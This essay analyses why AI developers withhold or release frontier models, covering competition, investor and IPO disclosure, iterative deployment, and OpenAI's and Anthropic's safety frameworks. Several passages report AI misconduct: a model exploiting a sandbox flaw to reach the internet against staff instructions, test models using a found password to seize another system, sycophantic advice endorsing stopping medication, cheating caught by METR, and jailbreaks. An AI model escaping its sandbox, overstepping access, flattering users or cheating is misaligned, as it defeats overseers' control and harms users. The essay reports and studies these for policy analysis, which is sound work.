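Most of these waits were short, which gives some support to the argument from competition, since companies that felt no pressure would probably have taken longer. Google had a stated safety reason to hold back Argon, but paying users still got it within two weeks. OpenAI had a stronger reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, yet customers had its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after the news of the cancellation, despite the pause in training. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "critical" for hacking, the same level that had led it to delay GPT-6 Astra in August. This time it gave ordinary subscribers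 immediate access, with closer monitoring and stricter filters.

The Mythos case fits less well. Anthropic itself made that level of ability publicly available, and there is no evidence that a rival's launch determined the timing. Competition could still have mattered, because GPT-5.5 gave Anthropic a reason to finish its safeguards quickly.

Developers that publish their models' weights put another kind of pressure on companies that hold back. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, or 8 points on its index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier.

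At the average lag of four months, an open-weight equivalent of Fable 5 would have appeared around October, about seven and a half months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. The four months measure only how far open-weight models trail closed models that people can already buy, so any time a closed model spends inside the company adds to the delay. Withholding a model may also slow rivals by preventing them from distilling it.

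The index measures general ability, so open-weight models could match Mythos Preview at hacking earlier or later than that. Once one does, anybody can download it and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the filters at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google will protect people much less. Those companies will then have weaker safety reasons to restrict the same abilities. If they still restrict them, it will be fair to suspect they had other reasons.

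## Fundraising and recruitment as reasons to reveal capabilities

A company that keeps a model from its customers may still want investors and researchers to know about it. Investors want evidence before they invest, and researchers want to work where the best results are and to get credit for them. But neither group needs the company to release the model. An investor can watch a demonstration under a confidentiality agreement, and a researcher can publish a theorem without releasing the model that helped find it.

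### What investors see

AI development is so expensive that even fast-growing companies keep raising money. Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* that Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round, at a valuation of $965 billion. The round took place in May 2026, when the public could not use Mythos Preview. Fable 5, the first publicly available model of similar ability, came out on 9 June. The system card, the experience of the selected organisations using Mythos Preview, and fast-growing revenue from older models were apparently enough for investors.

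Companies can also attract investment by showing a model privately. Bill Gates has described watching OpenAI's new model answer questions from an advanced biology exam in September 2022, six months before GPT-4's release. Microsoft, which he co-founded, had early access to GPT-4 that autumn and announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023. ChatGPT's success probably influenced the decision too, but Microsoft didn't have to wait for GPT-4's release before investing.

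The best evidence that investors speed up releases comes from September 2026. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), three sources said that Anthropic was thinking of launching a model before its initial public offering (IPO) to counter OpenAI's momentum after GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 came out three days later. The sources mentioned both the rival and the offering, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The offering may have brought Opus 5.5 forward, but Anthropic still held back other models. METR found three finished but unreleased models at the company in November, two weeks before the shares began trading.

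### Results from models outsiders could not use

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score for a human contestant. OpenAI published the proofs, and three former medallists graded them. Any good mathematician could check the proofs, but nobody outside the company could confirm that the model had kept to the contest's time limit and worked without the internet, or find out how many attempts OpenAI had discarded. Google announced the same score two days later. The contest's graders had marked the answers from Google's model, but they couldn't check how it had produced them either.

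On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Next Web reported that the same model was behind OpenAI's September claim to have solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. Many manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

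Outsiders could check the Lean proofs by computer and the other results by reading them, though the reading will take a while. But the number of correct results doesn't show how often the model succeeds. If it produced 722 correct results from 1,000 problems, its success rate was 72%. If it attempted 100,000 problems, the rate was under 1%, and a mathematician who got access to the model might be disappointed.

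Rivalry seems to bring out results like these. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI took on the Navier-Stokes problem after hearing that other researchers were close to solving it, and reportedly spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 AI agents. One of those researchers was Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the Riemann proof. His collaborator, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, said OpenAI had followed the same route they were taking. OpenAI strongly denies accusations that it used unpublished work mathematicians had shared with its tools. Like the biologists' races to publish protein structures, this was a competition for credit and did not involve customers.

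Alpöge published his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper. He had tried to produce an ordinary written version, but it passed 250,000 pages, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026).

Nobody has to read all of it. Lean confirms that the final statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the files. Mathematicians then have the much smaller job of confirming that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the files contain no hidden assumptions. Andrew Sutherland, who ran one of the successful computer checks, told Eisenstadt and Metz that other professional mathematicians had run theirs on several different systems. As of late November, the proof was probably right but not yet generally accepted. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication and at least two years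 of scrutiny before it awards its $1 million prize.

Outsiders can check much less about the model. Alpöge says he steered the work towards the right setting and Claude supplied the crucial step. He also published a timeline covering 6 October to 16 November, which he says Claude compiled. Without the model or a full record of the work, nobody else can tell how much he contributed, how much computing it took, or whether Claude could do something similar again. Even Anthropic seems to have misjudged what was coming, since it said in August that it did not expect the methods Claude was then using to lead to a proof.

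Mathematics suits this kind of display unusually well because outsiders can check a proof without trusting whoever or whatever found it. They have no comparable way to check a claim that a model doubles the speed of AI research. Outsiders are therefore likely to see good evidence of what internal models can do in mathematics but rather poor evidence of what they can do elsewhere.

### Billions for a company with nothing to show

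Safe Superintelligence is the main counterexample to the idea that investors demand evidence of capabilities. Ilya Sutskever co-founded it in June 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI. It raised $1 billion that September and a reported $2 billion the following April. Its reported valuation rose from $5 billion to $32 billion between the two rounds. It released nothing before either round and had no product on sale by the end of 2025.

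| Company and date | Sum raised | Reported valuation | What the public could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence, September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Nothing |
| Safe Superintelligence, April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Nothing |
| Thinking Machines Lab, July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Nothing |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Older Claude models |
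| Anthropic, November 2026 | $94 billion | $1.7 trillion | Newer Claude models, but not its best internal ones |

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion about three months before releasing its first product. This suggests that Safe Superintelligence was not the only company that could raise money before releasing a product.

Investors presumably relied on the founders' records. Sutskever had helped write some of the most influential papers in the field, so his earlier openness made it easier for him to raise money later without revealing his work. Few people have a record like that. The sums are also small for a frontier developer. Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion is about 2% of the $141.1 billion that Anthropic had raised by the end of June 2026. Founders can evidently raise enough on their reputation to fund a research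 laboratory, but nobody has yet shown that they can raise enough this way for the data centres that frontier developers are now building.

Daniel Gross, a co-founder and the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta in the summer of 2025, after Meta had reportedly tried to buy the company. There is no sign that he left because Safe Superintelligence's work was secret.

### Researchers who wanted users

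The best example of researchers leaving over unreleased work comes from Google. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer worked on Meena, the chatbot that became LaMDA, and wanted to let the public use it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Google's executives repeatedly refused, citing safety and fairness, and that the two left in 2021 even though chief executive Sundar Pichai asked them to stay. They started Character.AI, which let anyone talk to chatbots. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal to license Character.AI's technology and bring both men back.

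Google had published a paper about Meena in January 2020 and demonstrated LaMDA on stage in May 2021, so Shazeer and De Freitas already had credit for their work. Shazeer was also well known for co-writing the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But both men wanted people to use what they had built. A company can't satisfy researchers like them with only a paper or a demonstration.

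But Shazeer and De Freitas are only two people, and they may also have wanted to run a company and get rich. The eight people who wrote the transformer paper all eventually left Google, and most started companies, for varied reasons. Their departures show that Google had trouble keeping ambitious researchers, but only the reporting on Shazeer and De Freitas clearly connects leaving with an unreleased model.

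Evidence from outside AI also suggests that scientists care about publishing. In a 2004 study, the economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same biologists and found that employers who let scientists publish tended to offer lower salaries. If AI researchers are similar, a secretive company could attract them by paying more. The largest AI companies can afford to do this, so they may be able to stay secretive without losing staff.

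Alpöge messaged Dario Amodei about the proof late on Sunday 15 November, and wrote that there was "a constraint to respect", apparently the share offering. He published on his personal website that Friday, the day after trading began. He called the timing "horrible", but said he "just could not live if I waited even longer". Anthropic took no part in the announcement and declined to comment on it. Alpöge anticipated the cynical view that the publicity suited a newly listed company, and called it false. If his account is accurate, the result came out because he was impatient, and the company's only effect was to delay it by a few days.

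### What a share offering brings out

To sell shares to the American public, a company must file a prospectus describing its business, its finances and the risks to investors. Anthropic filed a confidential draft with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, on 1 June 2026, and published its prospectus on 26 October. A version had circulated among investors before that, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

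The public version revealed things about Anthropic's models that outsiders had not known. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* describes two of them. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month to protect it better against theft. Four of its models had reached real computer systems during tests because a testing partner had left the internet connected by mistake. One found a stored password and used it to take control of another organisation's system. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight.

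The filing also gives a rough idea of how much computing Anthropic uses internally. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at most 27% of this went to serving customers and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and internal use. Readers can't tell which models used the computing that didn't serve customers or how good those models were, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

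In an amended version, Anthropic said that it might soon reach its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, though it had not found that any current model had passed it. The company also admitted that it had not always spotted large accelerations promptly. Investors therefore got useful information about internal progress without a model release.

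The prospectus's discussion of release plans supports the argument from competition in general terms. Anthropic wrote that new models drive its revenue and that a developer can't stay at the frontier without releasing models in a "continuous and overlapping cadence" (quoted in Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). More than 80% of its revenue in the most recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A company in that position can't stop releasing models for long, but it can still sell models weaker than its best.

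Anthropic gave no release dates. It also told investors that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", a line Mowshowitz highlighted. This presumably protects it against claims from investors that Amodei's essay misled them, in either direction. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz also says that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Investors who accept this may be happy for Anthropic to keep its best models for its own researchers.

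Investors in a listed company follow its progress every day, but Anthropic's investors can do little about its decisions except sell their shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a separate trust can appoint a majority of the board. A fund manager who wanted Anthropic to release a model therefore could not force it to by voting.

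Listing also makes private showings harder. An SEC rule called Regulation FD generally stops listed companies from giving important information to selected investors before everyone else, unless the recipients agree to keep it confidential. A start-up can let a few funds try its best model, but a listed company that wants to impress the market with one usually has to tell the public about it. A listed company can often still stay silent, because American law has no general duty to disclose every important fact. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over pure silence, though they can sue over a statement that an omission makes misleading.

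### Whether the law discourages capability figures

During an offering, companies usually observe a quiet period, limiting public statements so that they don't seem to be promoting shares outside the prospectus. Anthropic cited the quiet period when it declined to answer questions in October for the Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

Mowshowitz suggested that securities law might also explain why Anthropic had not matched OpenAI's perplexity figures. Anthropic's quiet period lasted until 14 December, 25 days after trading began. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets shareholders sue over a prospectus that left out something important. If Anthropic published a striking figure in November, shareholders could ask why it hadn't been in the prospectus, and lawyers could challenge every choice made in calculating it.

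This is a reason for caution, but the law doesn't prohibit such figures. SEC rules let a company that is going public keep releasing the kind of factual information it regularly gives to customers, as long as it isn't aimed at investors. Forecasts don't get this protection, so publishing an existing model's score is safer than predicting the next model's.

Anthropic's conduct also suggests that the law doesn't prevent it from disclosing capabilities. Within days of filing its confidential draft, it published *When AI builds itself*, with previously unreported internal data, including the claim that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. METR published its assessment on 5 November, with Anthropic's permission, while the offering was under way. Microsoft published a perplexity figure that month too, but it has been listed for decades and was not in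 a quiet period, so this shows only that the ordinary rules for listed companies allow such disclosures.

Anthropic then published its own figures before the quiet period ended. On 4 December, *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) linked to a new post in which Anthropic shared its pretraining loss, essentially the measure OpenAI had published twelve days earlier. The post also mentioned an internal model that scored 186.3 on Anthropic's capabilities index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best model the public could use. One reader calculated that if scores had kept rising at the pace between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, they would have reached 185 in mid-November, so the internal model was roughly on trend.

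The law may therefore have delayed Anthropic's figures by a week or two, or affected how the company presented them. The law doesn't explain why Anthropic hadn't published its pretraining loss before it began preparing to sell shares, or why other developers haven't published theirs.

### A leader that doesn't need the money

A dominant leader would feel less pressure from investors if it could pay for its research out of profits, but those profits would have to be very large. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that Anthropic made its first operating profit, almost $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. It also held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, but it still sold shares. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* puts its contractual obligations at $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter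 rate. So a leader could be profitable and still need investors, at least while it was buying computing power on this scale.

Google had less reason to reveal its capabilities while it was holding LaMDA back, because advertising profits paid for its research and no rival was offering a popular chatbot. It still needed researchers, and it lost two important ones partly because it wouldn't release their work. That pressure didn't force a release, and Google kept LaMDA from the general public until after ChatGPT came out.

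A dominant leader would probably find recruitment easier than Google did, because it could offer researchers access to a model that nobody else had. It could show candidates the model after they signed a confidentiality agreement. It would have to tell some of them that it was ahead, and the secret would become harder to keep as it told more people. But rumours about a strong model would not give the public access to it. If the leader's models came to do most of its research, it would also need fewer researchers, and those it still needed would have a strong reason to stay.

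## Gradual public release as a policy, and whether it depends on rivals

OpenAI also says it releases models gradually because doing so makes AI safer, a reason unrelated to customers, investors or staff. Under this policy, which it calls iterative deployment, the company releases successive models, each somewhat more capable than the last, so that it and everyone else can learn from each one. A company that believed gradual release made AI safer would have a reason to keep releasing models even without rivals.

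### From GPT-2 to long-running models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It feared that people would use the model for spam and fake news, so it published only a version less than a tenth that size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had published their own copy of about the same size.

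From June 2020, OpenAI let selected developers send text to GPT-3 and get replies, but it didn't publish the model itself. It kept a waiting list until November 2021. Controlling access this way let OpenAI cut off anyone who misused the model and charge for its use.

OpenAI made gradual public release a general policy in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023. It argued that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one", and that releasing weaker systems first would leave fewer situations in which society had only one chance to get things right. But OpenAI also said it would change its plans significantly if the harms of release came to outweigh the benefits, and it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among those harms.

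By early 2025 OpenAI no longer held the view behind its caution over GPT-2. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it used to expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise on weak systems, treating them with more caution than their abilities warranted. OpenAI now sees AGI as one point in a long series of systems, where people learn something from each system about the next, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

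On 20 July 2026 OpenAI applied the term "iterative deployment" to a model that nobody outside the company could use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which a limited number of staff had tried. The model did things that the company's tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access. The company turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately, and then restored limited access. It said the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

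In 2023 the policy of iterative deployment was about learning from the public. By 2026 it also covered learning from the company's own staff, so a company can now say it is deploying iteratively without having released anything.

### Why small steps might be safer

The case for gradual public release starts from the idea that real use reveals faults that tests miss. If a fault turns up in one conversation out of 100,000, a thousand test conversations will miss it 99% of the time, but a million real conversations a day will produce about ten examples daily. OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), acknowledges that any one round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

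The model in the July report is an example. Staff asked it to improve on a public benchmark for training small language models and to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox that was supposed to keep it off the internet, then submitted its work. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, so OpenAI had little reason to test whether a model would find a way out.

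OpenAI also argues that society adapts better to small steps. People can see what a system does, form an opinion of it, change how they work and pass laws, then repeat this with a slightly better system. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* explains the appeal by saying that people prepare better when they have "concrete AIs to think about". This seems right, although laws often take years and models now come out every few weeks.

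Sudden jumps would be worse because everyone would have to deal with many new abilities at once. A copy of the 2023 essay on the Alignment Forum, filed under *Sam Altman*, includes a related argument that it would be safest for AGI to arrive soon and then develop slowly. If AGI came later, developers would have more unused computing power to use on it, and progress might be abrupt. This argument is about when companies should build AI, so a company could accept it without releasing anything.

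These reasons can conflict when progress speeds up. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by 1, 2, 4 and 8 points in four successive quarters, and the company thinks the public can adapt to at most 2 points a quarter.

| Quarter | Best internal model | Best public model | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 101 | 0 points |
| 2 | 103 | 103 | 0 points |
| 3 | 107 | 105 | 2 points |
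| 4 | 115 | 107 | 8 points |

A company that wanted to learn from real use would release the 115 in the fourth quarter, while one that wanted society to adapt in small steps would release the 107. The 2023 essay doesn't say which reason should take priority. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, anyone who sincerely believes in small steps already has some reason to hold models back.

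### The model that flattered its users

The best-known fault to emerge after a release was flattery. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and supporting someone's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In an account published on 2 May, OpenAI said that its tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process, and it released the update based on the test and trial results. It thought one cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signals that had limited it.

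This is decent evidence that public use reveals faults, since ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users identified the problem within days. OpenAI then added flattery to the things it tests for. But a few people had noticed something wrong before the launch, so a more cautious company could have found the fault without the public's help. User feedback was also part of the cause, because people like being flattered and OpenAI had trained the model partly on what they liked.

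It also helped that OpenAI could roll back the update. Some users may already have acted on bad advice, but the model stopped giving it once OpenAI restored the old version.

### What release can't undo or teach

Many of the harms people fear most from AI can't be reversed. A company can withdraw a chatbot, but that wouldn't stop a pandemic it had helped cause or recover weights that thousands of people had downloaded. OpenAI largely accepts this point. Its framework tracks only capabilities that could cause severe harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A footnote adds that for new kinds of severe harm, the company may need strong safeguards against things that have never happened. Learning from experience doesn't help much with such harms, because they would have to happen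 first.

The GitHub incident was a harmless example of a disclosure a company can't take back. OpenAI had not released the model that discovered the method, and it quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it. Several later records on the benchmark credit it, and one of the submissions that built on it came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

Lessons from weaker models may also fail to carry over. A company that watched its earlier models stop whenever they hit the edge of the sandbox might have concluded that the sandbox was secure and been wrong about the next model. OpenAI says in its 2025 statement that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive". Zvi Mowshowitz thought the statement very good on its own terms, but he disputes several of the assumptions behind it in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. I think the risk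 that lessons won't carry over is the hardest objection to answer, because the policy depends on each model resembling the next one, and people most need to be ready for the models that differ from earlier ones.

Critics also argue that releases speed up the race between companies. Google's hurried response to ChatGPT is the obvious example. If each release makes rivals hurry, the steps may stay small but come so fast that society has no more time to adapt than it would with one large jump. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic hopes to set an example that other companies will copy, but he says that racing to build advanced AI in order to set it encourages others to race too.

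A defender of gradual release could reply that rival companies would have reached the same point anyway. Over several years they probably would have, but that doesn't show they would have done it as fast.

### Whether OpenAI would do it without rivals

The release of GPT-3 is the best evidence that gradual public release doesn't depend on rivals. Nobody else was selling a comparable model in June 2020, yet OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers about two weeks after publishing the paper that described it. That is much faster than the seven months it took to release GPT-4. If competition is what forces companies to release their models, a company that far ahead had no need to release GPT-3.

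OpenAI did need money, though, and said at the time that selling access would help pay for its research. It ended the waiting list for GPT-3 three months after AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, began offering a model of similar size. OpenAI credited better safeguards, and the timing may well be a coincidence, but GPT-3 isn't an example of a company with no rivals giving everyone access.

The stated reasons for gradual release would apply just as well to a company with no close rivals. Its tests would still miss faults, and society would still need time to adapt. One of the exceptions, the worry about accelerating a race, would matter less to such a company unless its releases helped rivals catch up.

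However, the policy requires very little. The 2023 essay describes deploying "less powerful versions of the technology" but doesn't specify how much less powerful or how soon. A company a year ahead of everyone else could comply fully by releasing a year-old model every quarter. OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for months without obviously violating the policy.

The 2025 statement is looser still. In it, OpenAI says it may in future give some models only to people it trusts, or keep a model to itself and release things the model has made. So OpenAI was following its written policy when it reserved Astra's strongest hacking abilities for a few users. The second option is close to what some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly proposing in November 2026. In *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November 2025, OpenAI said that obviously nobody should deploy superintelligent systems,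 meaning systems far more capable than people, without being able to control them robustly. The policy may therefore recommend keeping the most capable systems internal.

Commercial need is a simpler explanation for most of the releases. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* notes that learning from real use "aligns well with their commercial strategy". OpenAI's reasoning may still be right and sincere, but its sincerity is hard to test because the company would have released nearly all of the same models to make money. In 2023 OpenAI cited a cap on its shareholders' returns as protection against taking dangerous commercial risks, but it removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

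I suspect OpenAI would still release something regularly if it had no rivals, mainly for the revenue and partly to learn. But I see nothing in the policy that would make it release its best model.

### What OpenAI may do if a rival is careless

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, defines two levels of dangerous capability. "High" means a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "critical" means it creates a new kind of risk. OpenAI promises not to release a model at either level without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. At the critical level, it also wants safeguards in place during development.

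Under a section called "Marginal risk", OpenAI may lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with high or critical capabilities and weaker safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admit the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

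Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60%. Anyone determined to misuse AI will go to the rival, so OpenAI's last few percentage points protect people much less than before. OpenAI could then settle for stopping 90%, perhaps in return for annoying fewer honest users or launching sooner. This reasoning is sensible for one company, but if every developer followed it, the least careful one would strongly influence everybody's standards.

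Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. This account gets the direction of the change right but leaves out the conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the updated framework followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

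Under a less noticed passage that may matter more, OpenAI's internal safety group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning what other companies have already released, when it decides whether the safeguards for any release are good enough. None of the conditions in the "Marginal risk" section applies here, including the public admission. Outsiders would learn if OpenAI used the formal clause, and there is no sign that it has, but they probably wouldn't learn if a rival's careless release had changed the outcome of an ordinary decision.

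A dominant leader could not use either provision, because no other company would have released a comparable model, so it would have to meet its own full standard every time. The framework therefore supports the weak form of the argument from competition, since it lets OpenAI release with lighter safeguards when rivals have gone first. But it does not require this, so a company could still choose to wait.

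The framework is also out of date. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to revise the framework before any model became critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way, but on 1 September OpenAI declared Astra critical for hacking under the existing framework. No finished replacement seems to have appeared since, so it is unclear whether OpenAI will keep the clause about rivals.

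### Anthropic and the significant lead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This main commitment made no exception for competition. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. Semafor reported that under this version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

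Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem, in which each company's restraint achieves little unless others join in. If Anthropic paused to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The new policy therefore separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations only in certain cases, such as when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

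GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports another justification. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold could force Anthropic to take very expensive measures or even pause, so the company had a reason not to admit it. This was a real flaw, but Anthropic could have fixed it by asking outsiders to judge whether models had crossed the thresholds, without making its caution depend on rivals.

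The change was also smaller than it looked. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions always allowed Anthropic to revise important commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that the company had let people think otherwise.

The new rule calls for caution when it would least harm Anthropic's competitive position. A six-month pause would leave Anthropic six months ahead if it started with a 12-month lead, but five months behind if it started with a one-month lead. A dominant leader would therefore have the least justification for continuing. If it paused releases, it would behave much as the argument from competition predicts, although for a different reason. If it kept training during that pause, the public would fall further behind, as with a joint slowdown.

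Somebody also has to decide whether a lead is significant, and Anthropic can't see its rivals' internal models. It could honestly believe it had no lead when it had a large one, and that belief would serve its interests.

| Commitment | When rivals are close and less careful | When the company is far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | May weaken safeguards, on conditions | Must meet its full standard |
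| Anthropic's policy, May 2025 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | The same |
| Anthropic's policy, since February 2026 | May pause, but doesn't promise to | Can't use rivals as a reason to carry on |

Later versions have kept the basic arrangement. Anthropic (2026) made clear in April that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

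Both companies have since promised or done more than these rules require. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which doesn't depend on rivals but leaves OpenAI to decide what is needed. On 30 November Anthropic said it had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. The article says that Anthropic has paused general releases of new advanced models but has kept releasing models in recent months, so it is unclear what the pause covers.

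Anthropic did this without claiming a significant lead, and Dario Amodei called the delays costly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which announced them, he writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards for the industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Such standards would make it easier for companies with close rivals to be cautious, but would do little to make any of them release a model.

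Anthropic may soon revise its position again. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is working on a policy that covers the speed of research as well as the release of dangerous models. A commitment to slow down regardless of what rivals do would go further than anything Anthropic has promised since February.

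## What outsiders cannot observe when a model stays internal

When a company keeps a model internal, whether for safety or for its own advantage, outsiders can't study it. Once a model is on sale, independent testers examine it, and some find things the developer didn't know or hadn't mentioned.

The simplest thing outsiders can do with a released model is run their own benchmarks. In December 2025, about four weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 4 hours and 49 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that for an 80% chance of success, the figure fell to 27 minutes. It adds that the test covered only 14 samples and links to a critic's detailed list of weaknesses in METR's test.

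Outsiders also try to break safeguards. Eleven days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that the model complied with all 50 harmful requests they tried.

Other outsiders study how a model behaves when someone changes it. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave people. OpenAI had not reported this effect, and its researchers later investigated it.

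Public access also lets researchers measure how AI affects people's work. In July 2025 METR published a randomised experiment in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Models have improved a lot since then, and METR (2025) later described a longer follow-up. But the experiment still gives reason to doubt employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which are often all that outsiders get for an unreleased model.

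Finally, ordinary users report faults. In February 2025 they found that xAI had instructed Grok 3 to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer seems to have confirmed the instruction, according to Stix and colleagues.

### How the public version differs

Outsiders can study only the version on sale, which may differ considerably from the one staff use. Public models refuse many dangerous requests, so it is hard to measure how well they could carry them out. Someone who tested Fable 5's hacking ability in June would mostly have been testing Claude Opus 4.8, because Fable 5 passed such requests to the older model.

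Companies also tend to show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, METR could read the full reasoning. This helped it catch many cases of the model cheating and judge that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. Both would have been much harder for a customer who saw only the finished answers.

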